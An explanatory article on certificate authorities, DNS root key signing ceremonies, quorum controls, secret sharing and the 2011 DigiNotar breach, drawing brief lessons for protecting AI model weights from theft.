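# Certificate authority failures and DNS root key ceremony disruptions, and their lessons for guarding AI model weights

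## What are certificate authorities, the DNS root key and key ceremonies?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that confirms, with a digital signature, that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers check these signatures whenever they open a secure connection. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers, also has a signature scheme, in which every signature traces back to a single key, the DNS root key. Anyone who controls a CA's key or the DNS root key can make a false website or a forged address pass for a genuine one. The organisations that hold the most important keys therefore store them in tamper-resistant hardware and do the most sensitive work with them in key ceremonies, which follow a written script in front of witnesses or cameras. The DNS root has had key ceremonies since 2010.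 Both systems have a long public record of failures, which AI developers and others with secrets to guard have reason to study.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Both systems rely on public key cryptography. A program generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Working out the private key from the public one should be infeasible for any attacker.

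When someone types example.org into a browser, the server that answers sends its public key and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from that connection. An impostor on the same café network could do the same with their own key pair, because a public key alone doesn't show who owns it.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given website or organisation. To get one, the owner of example.org showed a CA that they controlled the name, for instance by publishing a random value that the CA had chosen. The server sends the certificate along with its key, and the browser checks the CA's signature using the CA's own public key. The browser must get that public key from a source that an impostor cannot tamper with, so the makers of browsers and operating systems ship their software with a list of CA keys. A public key that software accepts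 without further proof is called a trust anchor.

### From root key to website

The key on the browser's list is the CA's root key, which does not sign website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a rulebook that CAs and browser makers maintain together, limit the root key to a few uses, mainly signing certificates for the CA's other keys. These include the issuing keys, which stay online and sign customers' certificates.

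Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, publishes its certificate chains. In one of them, an issuing key called YR1 signs a website's certificate, and a root key called Root YR signs YR1's certificate. Let's Encrypt created Root YR in September 2025, and browser makers have not yet added it to their lists of trusted roots. Until they do, the chain includes a certificate for Root YR signed by an older root, ISRG Root X1. The browser checks the three signatures and stops at X1, which is on its list.

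Splitting the work this way limits the damage if an attacker obtains an issuing key. The rules require the CA to revoke that key's certificate within seven days, and it can use the offline root key to certify a replacement. No higher key can revoke a compromised root key, so browser and operating system makers have to remove it from their lists themselves. Their decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates is known as distrust.

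The browser's check succeeds when the chain reaches any root on the list, and nothing in an ordinary chain ties example.org to the CA that its owner chose. A CA that the owner has never dealt with can therefore sign a certificate for example.org that browsers will accept, so every website's security depends on the most careless CA on the list as well as on its own.

Domain owners can partly protect themselves by publishing a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. The CA/Browser Forum requires every CA to check for that record before signing. Browsers don't check it, so the record can stop an honest CA from making a mistake but does little against a CA whose systems an intruder controls. Mis-issuance means signing a certificate that the CA's own rules, or those of the browsers that trust it, did not allow, whether through a mistake or an intrusion.

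### The DNS root key

Before the browser can connect to example.org, it needs the site's IP address. It asks a resolver, a server that an internet provider or company typically runs for its users. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks one of the DNS root servers, which refers it to the servers for .org. Those refer it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. The original DNS had no signatures, so a resolver could not tell a forged answer from a real one.

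DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the DNS, adds the signatures. Each zone (the part of the DNS that one operator manages) has its own keys, and the parent zone publishes a signed fingerprint of them. To check the address of example.org, a resolver verifies the signature on the address with example.org's key, compares that key with the fingerprint in .org, and compares .org's key with the fingerprint in the root. The root has no parent to certify its key, so trust in the root is assumed rather than derived, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare explains. Resolvers store the public half of the root key as their trust anchor. A browser has a long list of roots and accepts a chain that ends at any of them, while a resolver normally relies on a single key.

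The DNS root has two kinds of key. The key signing key (KSK) signs only the root's keys, and the zone signing key (ZSK) signs everything else in the root zone every day. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, holds the KSK, and the American company Verisign holds the ZSK. Every three months Verisign replaces the ZSK, and ICANN uses the KSK in a ceremony to sign the keys for the coming quarter.

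Replacing the KSK is much harder, because every resolver that checks signatures must first learn the new key. The root has been through only two of these planned replacements, called rollovers. *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from IANA, the arm of ICANN that manages the root, dates the first to October 2018, after eight years with the original key. The second took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone to plan, though reports of some affected systems were still being assessed, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN is due to revoke the old key in January 2027.

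| Key | Holder | What it signs | How it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA root key | The CA, offline | The CA's other keys | Rarely, at a person's direct command |
| CA issuing key | The CA, online | Customers' certificates | All day, by software |
| Root KSK | ICANN, offline | The DNS root's keys | Every three months, in a ceremony |
| Root ZSK | Verisign | The rest of the DNS root | Daily, by software |

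Since 15 March 2026, CAs have had to check DNSSEC signatures, all the way up to the root, when they verify that an applicant controls a domain. For domains that use DNSSEC, the root KSK therefore helps secure the certificate as well as the address.

### What the hardware protects

A private key stored in an ordinary file is easy to copy, and the owner may never find out. Microsoft's *Securing PKI*, a guide for organisations that run their own CAs, warns that any number of copies of such a key can exist, and that marking the key "not exportable" in software does not count as protection.

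The usual safeguard is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a private key and uses it on command without revealing it. A computer sends the HSM something to sign and receives only the signature, so an intruder who takes over that computer will not find the key in its memory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) require CAs to keep their private keys, both root and issuing, in hardware validated to a recognised standard, such as level 3 of the American FIPS 140. Let's Encrypt (2015) reported storing both kinds in HSMs from the start.

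Once a key inside an HSM has been activated, usually with smart cards, the HSM signs whatever its controlling computer submits, without checking whether the request is legitimate. An intruder who controls that computer can get genuine signatures on false certificates without copying the key. Intruders did much the same at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in 2011. Issuing keys are the most exposed because customers expect certificates at any hour, so the keys have to stay active.

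The activation cards matter as much to security as the HSM itself. Microsoft points out that an attacker may be able to compromise a CA through badly stored cards without breaking into any computer. For the root KSK, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN for every activation card and publishes it in the document. Protection therefore depends on who can physically reach the cards, not on the PIN. IANA also requires enough card holders to remain present while the HSM is active.

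### Theft, misuse and loss of use

IANA's policy aims, among other things, to keep private keys secret, to ensure they are used only for their intended purpose, and to make them available when needed. Keys can be exposed, misused or unavailable, and these three failures call for different defences.

Once a thief has a copy of a key, nobody can take the copy back, so the only remedy is to revoke the key and replace it. If couriers lose track of a backup of a new KSK while carrying it between sites, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service, even without proof of theft.

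Someone can misuse a key without removing it from the HSM, by getting the HSM to sign something it should not. Locking the intruder out prevents new signatures, but certificates already signed stay valid until they expire or the CA revokes them. This is partly why certificate lifetimes matter. The CA/Browser Forum has capped them at 200 days since March 2026, and the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

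Loss of use is the opposite problem, in which the key is safe but its rightful holders cannot access it. A CA in this position cannot issue certificates. The DNS root would not be affected immediately, because each ceremony produces signatures for the next quarter, each valid for at most 21 days. If no further ceremony took place, the last of these signatures would expire, and resolvers that check DNSSEC would begin to reject the root's keys and the answers that depend on them.

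Defences against one kind of failure can make another more likely. Requiring an extra lock or an extra person makes a key harder to steal or misuse, but it also raises the chance that the key will be unavailable when it is needed. Spare copies reduce that risk but make theft and misuse easier.

### What gets a ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded and witnessed session in which people create, use, copy or destroy a sensitive key. It is called a ceremony because of its formality. According to Verisign, ceremonies for the DNS root are held both to produce the signatures and to let the participants see for themselves how that is done.

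When a CA creates a root key, the CA/Browser Forum requires it to follow a script, have an auditor present or record the whole process on video, and get an auditor's report afterwards on whether it followed its procedure. When a CA creates an issuing key for its own use, the script and the witness or video are only recommended. Many CAs create both kinds of key in one ceremony. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) describes a Let's Encrypt ceremony that produced two roots and six issuing keys. An authorised person must give a deliberate command for each later signing with a root key, so software alone cannot trigger one.

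The root KSK has stricter rules. IANA requires ceremonies to generate it and to install it on new equipment. IANA also uses it for routine signing at quarterly ceremonies, and destroys expired keys at ceremonies.

A key ceremony covers the creation of an issuing key but very little of its later use. CAs issue certificates day to day without a ceremony. Software checks each application and sends the request to the HSM, and the CA relies on access controls, automated checks and logs. A 47-day certificate needs replacing at least eight times a year, and no CA could gather witnesses for each replacement.

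### Quorums and secret sharing

Requiring a quorum, a minimum number of key holders who must take part, prevents one dishonest or careless person from using a root key alone, without letting one absent person block its use. The root key-signing key (KSK) needs 3 of 7 crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN and Verisign who each hold the key to a safe deposit box containing activation cards. The ceremony can go ahead with four officers missing, but two officers acting together cannot activate the KSK.

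The threshold has to be measured in independent people, though, not cards. In an example from Microsoft, three departments hold two cards each, and any three of the six cards activate a key. All three departments are meant to take part, but a department that gets hold of both its cards needs only one more from another department.

An organization can also split a secret so that only a quorum can recover it. Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. To let any 3 of 7 people recover a secret, a dealer encodes it in a parabola and gives each person a different point on the curve.

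Take 11 as the secret, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17 (arithmetic "modulo 17"). The dealer picks two random numbers, here 6 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 11 + 6x + 3x² (mod 17)

The secret is f(0). Person 1 receives the remainder when f(1), which is 20, is divided by 17, so their share is 3. Person 2's share is 1, because f(2) is 35. The seven shares are 3, 1, 5, 15, 14, 2 and 13, and the dealer then destroys the formula. Persons 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by taking three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 9 − 3 + 5 = 11. The same multipliers happen to work for persons 2, 4 and 6, who get 3 − 45 + 2 = −40, which is 11 modulo 17. Persons 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret is 6 plus person 3's share, modulo 17. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too, and they have learned nothing about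 it. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number large enough to hold a cryptographic key.

IANA uses this kind of threshold sharing for recovery, with a higher threshold of 5 of 7 shares. The shares make up a wrapping key, which encrypts other keys or files, so protecting it also protects them. The safes hold encrypted backups of the KSK, and if the HSMs fail, five share holders can restore the wrapping key on new hardware and decrypt the backups.

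AI laboratories face a related problem with model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model, and no one can revoke the stolen copy the way browser makers can stop trusting a key. A laboratory also can't lock the weights in a safe between quarterly meetings, because they must be in the memory of many machines all day to answer users. It can encrypt the stored copies and require a quorum to use the wrapping key, but the copies in use remain exposed, much like an issuing key.

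## How does the DNS root key ceremony work?

ICANN can keep the root KSK locked away for months because it needs the key for only one afternoon each quarter. It holds copies in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and Culpeper, Virginia, and the ceremonies alternate between the two sites. The latest took place in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, to sign Verisign's keys for January to March 2027. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, the timetable allowed four and a half hours, with the next day as a backup. A ceremony in 2022 involved 14 people and took six hours, according to Ondřej Filip's slides.

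### Who takes part

Most of the rules are in ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which publicly describes how ICANN guards the key, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which sets out the steps. The rules divide the work among roles so that nobody can reach the key alone. Each person may hold only one role, and nobody who helps guard the KSK may also help guard the ZSK. Before taking a role, a person must pass a background check on past jobs, references, education and, where the law allows, credit records. ICANN repeats the checks at least every five years.

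| Role | Works for | Holds | People | Needed for a signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | ICANN | The guard key to the deposit boxes | At least 2 per site | 1 |
| Internal witness | ICANN | Door access, together with an administrator | At least 2 per site | 2 |
| Equipment safe controller | ICANN | The combination of the safe with the HSMs | 2 per site | 1 |
| Credentials safe controller | ICANN | The combination of the safe with the smart cards | 2 per site | 1 |
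| System administrator | ICANN | The codes for programming the door locks | At least 2 per site | 1 |
| Crypto officer | Neither ICANN nor Verisign | The key to one deposit box | 7 per site | 3 |
| Recovery key share holder | Neither ICANN nor Verisign | One share of the wrapping key | 7 for both sites | None |

A signing needs at least nine people, six from ICANN and three from outside. Administrators, witnesses and system administrators may work at both sites, but safe controllers and crypto officers may not.

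Some of the controls these people operate stop an unauthorised person from using the key, while others only leave evidence that it happened.

### From the front door to the smart cards

Preparations start weeks before the ceremony. IANA's security staff write the script, and IANA publishes a draft so outsiders can follow the ceremony line by line. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* describes the ceremonies as public events, with a live broadcast and room for a few observers.

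ICANN must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, in case the KSK has become unusable. Staff would discover this at the ceremony at the latest and would then have 48 hours to create a replacement. Resolver operators would have at least 30 days to install its public half before the existing signatures expired. The November 2026 ceremony took place 50 days before the new quarter.

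On the day, the group passes through a series of locked areas, which ICANN calls tiers. Each is harder to enter than the one before, and the doors require two forms of authentication. A ceremony administrator can walk through the outer three tiers alone but needs an internal witness to enter the ceremony room. The safe room is a cage that opens off the ceremony room. Only an administrator and a witness together can unlock it, and the same rule applies to staying inside. Crypto officers and safe controllers have no door access of their own, so staff escort them throughout.

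These doors are meant to prevent unauthorized entry, while cameras and automatic logs provide evidence of entry. The doors also have ordinary keys for emergencies such as a fire or a failure of the electronic locks. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025), the company that runs the building holds one key, and another is kept in a sealed bag nearby. Using either key bypasses the two-person rule and must set off an alarm, which alerts ICANN.

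IANA also divides control over the access system. Only the system administrator knows the codes for adding or removing a cardholder, but the ceremony administrator and the witness have to escort the system administrator into the safe room to enter the codes. After every ceremony, IANA's staff compare the list of people with access against the list of people who should have it.

The safe room contains two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs and the encrypted backups of the KSK, and the credentials safe holds the deposit boxes with the activation cards. Each safe has its own pair of controllers who know its combination, and one controller from each pair must attend. The combinations are a preventive control, but they can also keep authorized users out, as happened in 2020 when a safe would not open.

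Each deposit box opens only with two keys. The ceremony administrator has a guard key that works in every box, and each crypto officer has a key that works only in their own. Three officers take out their smart cards this way, and the staff bring the HSM from the equipment safe.

Every HSM and every set of cards comes out of storage in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, which shows damage if anyone has opened it. Anyone who reaches the bag can tear it open, but if an intruder replaced it to hide a theft, the new number would not match the record from the last ceremony. IANA requires sealed, numbered bags for all such media whenever a trusted person is not watching them.

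### The laptop and the HSM

The laptop that sends signing requests to the HSM has no network connection, so an attacker cannot reach it remotely during a ceremony. Staff carry files to and from it on removable media.

An offline computer could still run software that someone altered beforehand. IANA therefore publishes the laptop's entire operating system as a file, together with its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone can download the file and check that its hash matches the published one. Checking the hash before the laptop starts prevents the use of altered software, and publishing the file lets outsiders look for faults later. A matching hash shows only that the software is the published version, which may contain mistakes, so ICANN also requires outside reviewers to examine the critical parts of the signing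 software.

The administrator sets the laptop's clock and the wall clock by hand, to within three minutes of the correct time. This is only for evidence, so that the laptop's logs line up with the video.

The crypto officers then insert their cards into the HSM one at a time. The HSM cannot sign with fewer than three cards, so the hardware enforces the quorum as a preventive control. Only a rule keeps the officers in the room while the HSM is active, so they could in principle leave.

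### Checking and signing Verisign's request

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) notes that in most zones one organisation operates both kinds of key. At the root, Verisign must send its public keys for the coming quarter to ICANN in a file called a key signing request. If an attacker replaced that file with one containing their own keys, the ceremony would give those keys a genuine signature, and the attacker could then sign a false version of the whole DNS root.

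Several checks guard against such a swap. Verisign uploads the file over a connection that authenticates both sides. Before the ceremony, ICANN's staff calculate the file's hash and compare it with Verisign's by a separate route, such as a phone call. Verisign also signs each set of keys in the file with its own private key, which shows that the sender holds that key as well as the public one.

At the ceremony, IANA allows either of two ways to check Verisign's signing request. A Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out the request's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, while the room compares it with the hash on the laptop. Alternatively, the signing software can check that the request follows from the last one Verisign sent. Either check happens before the HSM signs anything, so it prevents misuse rather than only recording it. However, the hash comparison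 would not detect an intruder inside Verisign who tampered with the request before Verisign calculated the hash, because the two hashes would still match.

The HSM then signs a separate set of keys for each of the nine slots, of about ten days, that ICANN divides a quarter into. Each signature lasts 21 days, so signatures overlap, and Verisign can keep publishing valid ones if a change of slot runs late. Verisign receives the signed sets in another file and checks them with the public half of the KSK.

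In 2026 the operators had to do more than this, because the KSK rollover was under way. The November ceremony produced four signing logs. One covers the next planned stage of the rollover, and the others cover pausing or reversing it. Because ICANN signed for these possibilities in advance, it would not need another ceremony if something went wrong with the new key. It treats signatures for future use as confidential.

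### Locking up and publishing

The participants deactivate the HSM before they put it away, again with three cards. ICANN prefers to use the cards of officers who did not take part in the activation, since a card left unused for years could fail when needed. Kim Davies, in *A revised edition of the Root Zone KSK DNSSEC Practice Statement*, writes that the crypto officers and share holders suggested this to confirm that the spare cards work.

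Nobody may leave until the HSM and the cards are back in their safes in signed, sealed bags. The administrator and the witness check that the safes have locked.

Afterwards IANA publishes the record of the ceremony. The record for November 2026 includes the proposed script, the copy that participants annotated during the ceremony, footage from three cameras, the operating system files and their hashes, and logs from the signing software, the laptop and the HSM. IANA also publishes records of some work on the safes. Staff maintained both safes at Culpeper the day before the ceremony of 30 April 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* lists a script and camera footage for each. ICANN keeps its audit data for at least a year on site and ten more in an archive. An independent accounting firm audits the operation every year.

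All of these materials provide evidence, but an observer who notices a mistake on the live broadcast has no formal power to halt the ceremony. When something departs from the script, the ceremony administrator consults the internal witness and then alone decides what to do. Both work for ICANN. IANA treats each exception as an incident that staff must document, and outside witnesses can publicly object to what they saw. The ceremonies' long list of exceptions helps show whether such records catch mistakes and misconduct in practice.

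### The recovery key share holders

The recovery key share holders, whose shares can restore the KSK if the HSMs fail, do not take part in ordinary ceremonies. Like the crypto officers, they are volunteers from outside ICANN.

Each of the seven share holders keeps a smart card with one share of the wrapping key, usually in a bank deposit box close to home. They live in different parts of the world, so a fire or an earthquake at an ICANN site would not destroy the shares. A thief who collected five shares would still need the encrypted backups, which stay in the equipment safes and can't be reached without an administrator, a witness and a safe controller. ICANN's staff cannot decrypt the backups using only what is on site.

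Since a share may sit untouched for years, IANA asks every holder to prove once a year that they still have it. If a holder becomes unavailable, its staff try to recover the share and examine its bag. They may pass an intact share to a successor, but if they cannot rule out tampering, they are supposed to treat the share as compromised. Replacing the whole set requires all seven holders to attend.

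The separation between the two volunteer groups has weakened a little. On ICANN's newer HSMs, a different key protects the copies, and ICANN allows five of seven recovery key share holders or crypto officers to reassemble it. The officers, who are already needed for ordinary use, can now help with recovery too.

### One chance in a million

ICANN aims for a less than 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a group could work together to get past the controls, assuming 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest.

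A simplified model, which is not ICANN's own calculation, shows how the target could be met. Suppose that each person is dishonest with probability 0.05, independently of everyone else, and that dishonest people always cooperate. The conspirators need at least three of the seven crypto officers at one site. The chance that exactly three are dishonest is

35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0036

where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven brings the total to about 0.0038, or 1 in 270.

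That falls far short of the target, so the rest of the protection has to come from the staff. The conspirators also need an administrator and a witness to enter the safe room, and a controller for each of the two safes. If one person holds each of these four roles, the probability that all four are dishonest is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Multiplying this by the earlier result gives about 1 in 43 million. The recovery route requires five dishonest share holders, an administrator, a witness and an equipment safe controller, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.3 billion.

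The figure of 1 in 43 million is too favourable, though, because each role has more than one person. Either of two controllers can open a safe, so the conspirators need only one dishonest controller. They can also choose among the administrators and witnesses. IANA wants at least two of each and would prefer four of each across both sites. The table shows the odds after accounting for this choice, with and without requiring three officers.

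| Staff available at one site | Officers needed | Officers not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person in each of the four roles | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Two in each role | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Four administrators, four witnesses, two controllers for each safe | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 3,100 |

With the larger staff, the model narrowly misses the target, even with the officers. More administrators make it less likely that illness will cancel a ceremony, but they also give conspirators more people to recruit. The result is also sensitive to the 5% dishonesty rate. With one person in each role, doubling it to 10% makes successful collusion about 110 times as likely.

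The model's weakest assumption is independence, because the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for ICANN. They share managers, and a single order, threat or financial crisis could affect them all. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a cause compromises all four. With one person in each role and three dishonest officers still required, the overall chance rises from 1 in 43 million to about 1 in 265,000. The overall chance exceeds the target if the common cause is likelier than about 1 in 3,800. Nobody has data on how likely such a cause is, and ICANN's figure of 5% is also an assumption.

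The crypto officers limit the damage because they are not affiliated with ICANN and are not bound by instructions from its management. If all the staff conspired, they would still need three officers, and the chance of getting them is 1 in 270 in the model. The officers' independence therefore protects the key more than simply multiplying the probabilities suggests, provided that the staff really do need them.

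The model overstates the risk of collusion in one respect. It assumes that any dishonest people will find and trust each other, when someone willing to steal might never risk approaching a colleague. It also leaves out the case where an honest group signs a bad request because of misleading software, which the hash checks protect against.

### When the officers cannot come

The staff do not strictly need the officers to activate the HSMs. IANA requires each site to store everything needed for activation, including the officers' smart cards. The officers take home only the keys to the boxes that hold the cards, and the boxes can be drilled open.

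Olaf Kolkman wrote *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony* (2015) after taking part in the 23rd ceremony. According to Kolkman, in an emergency ICANN's staff would open the credentials safe, drill the deposit boxes, tear open the bags and use the cards to activate the HSM.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill the boxes. If the officers cannot attend, staff should look for another date. If the existing signatures would expire before then, staff drill the boxes, film the event and sign statements about it. If there is enough time, the officers can instead send their keys ahead in tamper-evident packaging, as they did for a ceremony during the pandemic in 2020. Once enough officers can travel again, ICANN holds an extra ceremony with them and gives them new keys.

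ICANN is willing to break open the boxes because too few crypto officers might be able to attend. They are volunteers, and IANA notes that no contract obliges them to turn up. If five of the seven at a site could not attend and there were no way around their locks, ICANN could not sign there. If this happened at both sites, the root's signatures would eventually expire.

However, the officers do not physically prevent misuse by the staff. Without them, the simplified model gives a 1 in 160,000 chance of misuse, about six times worse than the target, or 1 in 11,000 with two people in each staff role. IANA also has a procedure for forcing a safe when its combination is lost, so a drill could replace the safe controllers too. Counting accomplices is then of little use, because a determined group inside ICANN would have to worry more about alarms, cameras and visible damage than about recruiting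 the right people.

Kolkman describes the ceremony as having an audit role, in which the officers look for signs of forced entry to the boxes and of tampering with the bags. An officer's own key should still turn the lock, and the bag inside should be intact. After checking at the 23rd ceremony, Kolkman published a statement that there were no signs of compromise and that the two exceptions that day gave no cause for concern. The same statement from ICANN would carry less weight, because the check is meant to catch tampering by ICANN's own staff.

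The probability without officers is therefore the relevant one for staff who do not mind being found out. To use the KSK secretly, staff would need the cooperation of three officers, or a way to open the boxes and bags without leaving a trace, plus some way to deal with the cameras and logs. The officers make secrecy difficult, and IANA's policy describes undetected theft, tampering or unauthorised use of the KSK as "completely unacceptable".

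However, officers may not discover tampering until the next ceremony. Culpeper held ceremonies in November 2025, April 2026 and November 2026, 168 and 196 days apart. Door alarms and cameras might reveal a break-in at once, but if they failed or someone suppressed the recordings, the officers might not see the drilled box for half a year. An absent officer's bag can go unexamined for longer, because opening the box requires that officer's key.

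If the officers found that someone had forced open a box, and ICANN had announced no emergency, ICANN would have to suspect that someone had used the KSK. ICANN says it can create and publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours. Resolvers around the world would then have to install the new key, and any that did not would stop working once the root relied on it.

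## What failed at DigiNotar in 2011?

DigiNotar kept many of its signing keys active all the time, whereas ICANN activates the root KSK for one afternoon a quarter and then locks away the cards that activate it. In July 2011 an intruder who had taken over DigiNotar's servers used some of its keys to sign at least 531 false certificates. In August someone used one of the certificates to impersonate Google to internet users in Iran. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

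DigiNotar hired the security company Fox-IT to investigate on 30 August, and the Dutch interior ministry took the lead a few days later. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the case from about 400 disk images of 265 systems. The investigators had limited time, and the ministry cared more about the extent of the damage and the identity of the intruder than about every step of the intrusion, so the account is still incomplete.

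| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder takes over two public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the CA servers |
| 2 July | First attempts to sign false certificates |
| 10 July | First false certificates, 283 in one day |
| 18 July | 124 more false certificates |
| 19 July | A restored automated check reveals the false certificates |
| 20 July | Another 124, the last known |
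| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google users in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 3 September | The Dutch state takes over DigiNotar's operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

### From the public website to the CA servers

Notaries started DigiNotar as a private venture in 1998. It sold certificates for websites, for digital signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for government services such as the citizens' log-in and the vehicle and land registers. It signed them under the names of dozens of issuers, each with its own signing key. Some issuers served a single customer, such as the Dutch bar association. Eight servers ran the issuers, and an HSM on the same network held the keys.

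The servers and the HSM were in a guarded room. To get in, an employee had to use an electronic card at the outer door, pass a second card check on a separate system at a pair of interlocking doors, and then give a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve each certificate application before an employee in another room passed it to the CA software, which signed the certificate automatically.

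The intruder bypassed all of this because the servers in the guarded room were also on a network, and the doors controlled only physical access. The two-person approval took place in a separate program from the one that requested signatures, so anyone who could send commands directly to the CA software could skip it.

DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, with the public web servers on the outside and the CA servers deep inside. The investigators found that this layout matched good practice, but several controls between the layers failed. The web servers ran outdated software with known security holes. The firewall's 156 rules included many exceptions, one of which let a public web server connect to a database in the office network. All the CA servers belonged to one administrative domain, so a single administrator account could access all of them, and at least one administrator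 had a weak password. It is unknown how the intruder crossed from the office network to the CA network. The evidence points to a workstation that the investigators did not examine.

DigiNotar also had records that could have revealed the intrusion earlier. The firewall logged nearly 113 million connections in June and July, including attempts on 29 June by a public web server to contact the HSMs, which a web server had no reason to do. An intrusion prevention system in front of the firewall ran on its factory settings and produced many false alarms. DigiNotar did not discover the intruder through the firewall logs or the intrusion prevention system.

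The intruder needed more than a week to learn how the CA software worked, and did much of this outside office hours. Between 7 and 9 July, someone seems to have had old certificate requests signed again, including one for a Dutch municipality's website that was signed twice, with two different issuers' keys. If this was the intruder, as the investigators suspected, the intruder could sign certificates up to three days before the first obviously false one was issued.

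### Keys that were always ready to sign

Even with control of a CA server, the intruder could sign only after an authorised employee had activated the key by inserting a smart card into the HSM and entering a PIN. The intruder was working over the internet and, as far as anyone knows, had no card.

The automatic signing of revocation lists had removed this obstacle. Every issuer regularly publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, so that browsers can refuse them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found entries in the logs of six of the eight servers showing that the software produced these lists automatically. An issuer can't sign a list unless its key is active, so the keys must have stayed active in the HSM, with no employee inserting a card for each signature. This applied to 62 issuers, 27 of them on a test server.

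An HSM with an active key will sign a fraudulent certificate for google.com just as it signs a revocation list. An intruder was supposed to need both control of the CA server and the smart card that activates the key. Because the key was already active when the intruder arrived, control of the server was enough. The logs fit this explanation well, since all six issuers that signed the 531 known false certificates were also signing their revocation lists automatically.

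The 62 included DigiNotar's own root, whose key should have been offline. But the root server was on the same network as the others, the intruder had logged in to it, and the root key was signing lists unattended. Anyone who can use a root key can certify new issuing keys, which browsers would then trust. The investigators found no certificate for such a key. The 333 false certificates they recovered could not properly be used to sign others, but the investigators could not rule out that some of the ones they failed to recover could be.

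DigiNotar did not need to leave a root key active, because a root has little to sign and a person can do it by hand. Issuing keys must stay active to handle customers' applications and to sign revocation lists that fall due when nobody is in the building. For a key in constant use, the smart card protects against someone who steals or restarts the HSM, but it offers very little protection against someone who controls the server.

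The HSM still limited the damage in one respect. The investigators reported no evidence that the intruder had copied a key, so signing required continued access to DigiNotar's systems. On the morning of 20 July, staff opened the console of one CA server, saw it issuing false certificates, and shut it down. No known false certificate was issued after that.

### The record DigiNotar did not keep

After a break-in, a CA needs to know which of its keys the intruder could have used. DigiNotar could not determine this from its logs, because the intruder had full control of the servers that stored them. It could have done so from a record of when each smart card was in the HSM. If a key's card had been out of the HSM and the key inactive throughout the intrusion, the intruder could not have signed false certificates with that key, even with full control of the server.

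DigiNotar could not produce any record of when employees had used the cards, and it could account for only one of them. That card activated the keys for CCV, which handles electronic payments in shops, and DigiNotar said the card had been in a vault for the whole period. The CCV server's logs supported this, showing no activity between 17 June and 22 July and no automatic revocation lists.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse only for the CCV keys. The intruder had taken over the CCV server, like the other servers, and left password-cracking tools on it. The keys were apparently safe because the card needed to use them was locked away, which the investigators could establish because somebody knew where the card had been.

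DigiNotar could not prove that its other keys had not been misused, though some may well have been inactive throughout. An offline log, such as a sheet of paper in the safe with a date and signature for each use of a card, would have cost almost nothing and might have shown that they were not misused. DNS root key ceremonies routinely produce this kind of evidence in the annotated script, the numbers on the bags and the video.

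The investigators also pointed out that an inactive key was not necessarily safe, because an intruder could have set up a server to request a false certificate as soon as staff next activated the key for ordinary work. A useful record would therefore have had to cover every activation during the intrusion, however short.

### Why 531 is a minimum

The count of 531 false certificates comes from log entries on two servers. Investigators recognised the certificates as false by their strange names, of which there were only 53, including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. Of the certificates, 187 carried the names of rival CAs' roots, such as VeriSign and Thawte. The count could not include false certificates in the names of ordinary Dutch customers, because those would not have stood out.

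The investigators recovered 332 of the 531 false certificates from the servers' databases. They obtained one more, the Google certificate used in Iran, because a victim had posted it online. For the remaining 198 they had only log entries. The logs listed more false certificates than the databases did, which convinced the investigators that someone had deleted records.

They then compared the certificates in the databases, including deleted files they could restore, with a separate file of serial numbers that the CA software kept. Every certificate has a serial number, and 236 numbers in the file matched none of these certificates.

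| Server | Main use | Issuers signing lists automatically | False certificates in logs | Unexplained serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-CA | Website certificates | 10 | 446 | 203 |
| Relation-CA | Large customers | 8 | 85 | 0 |
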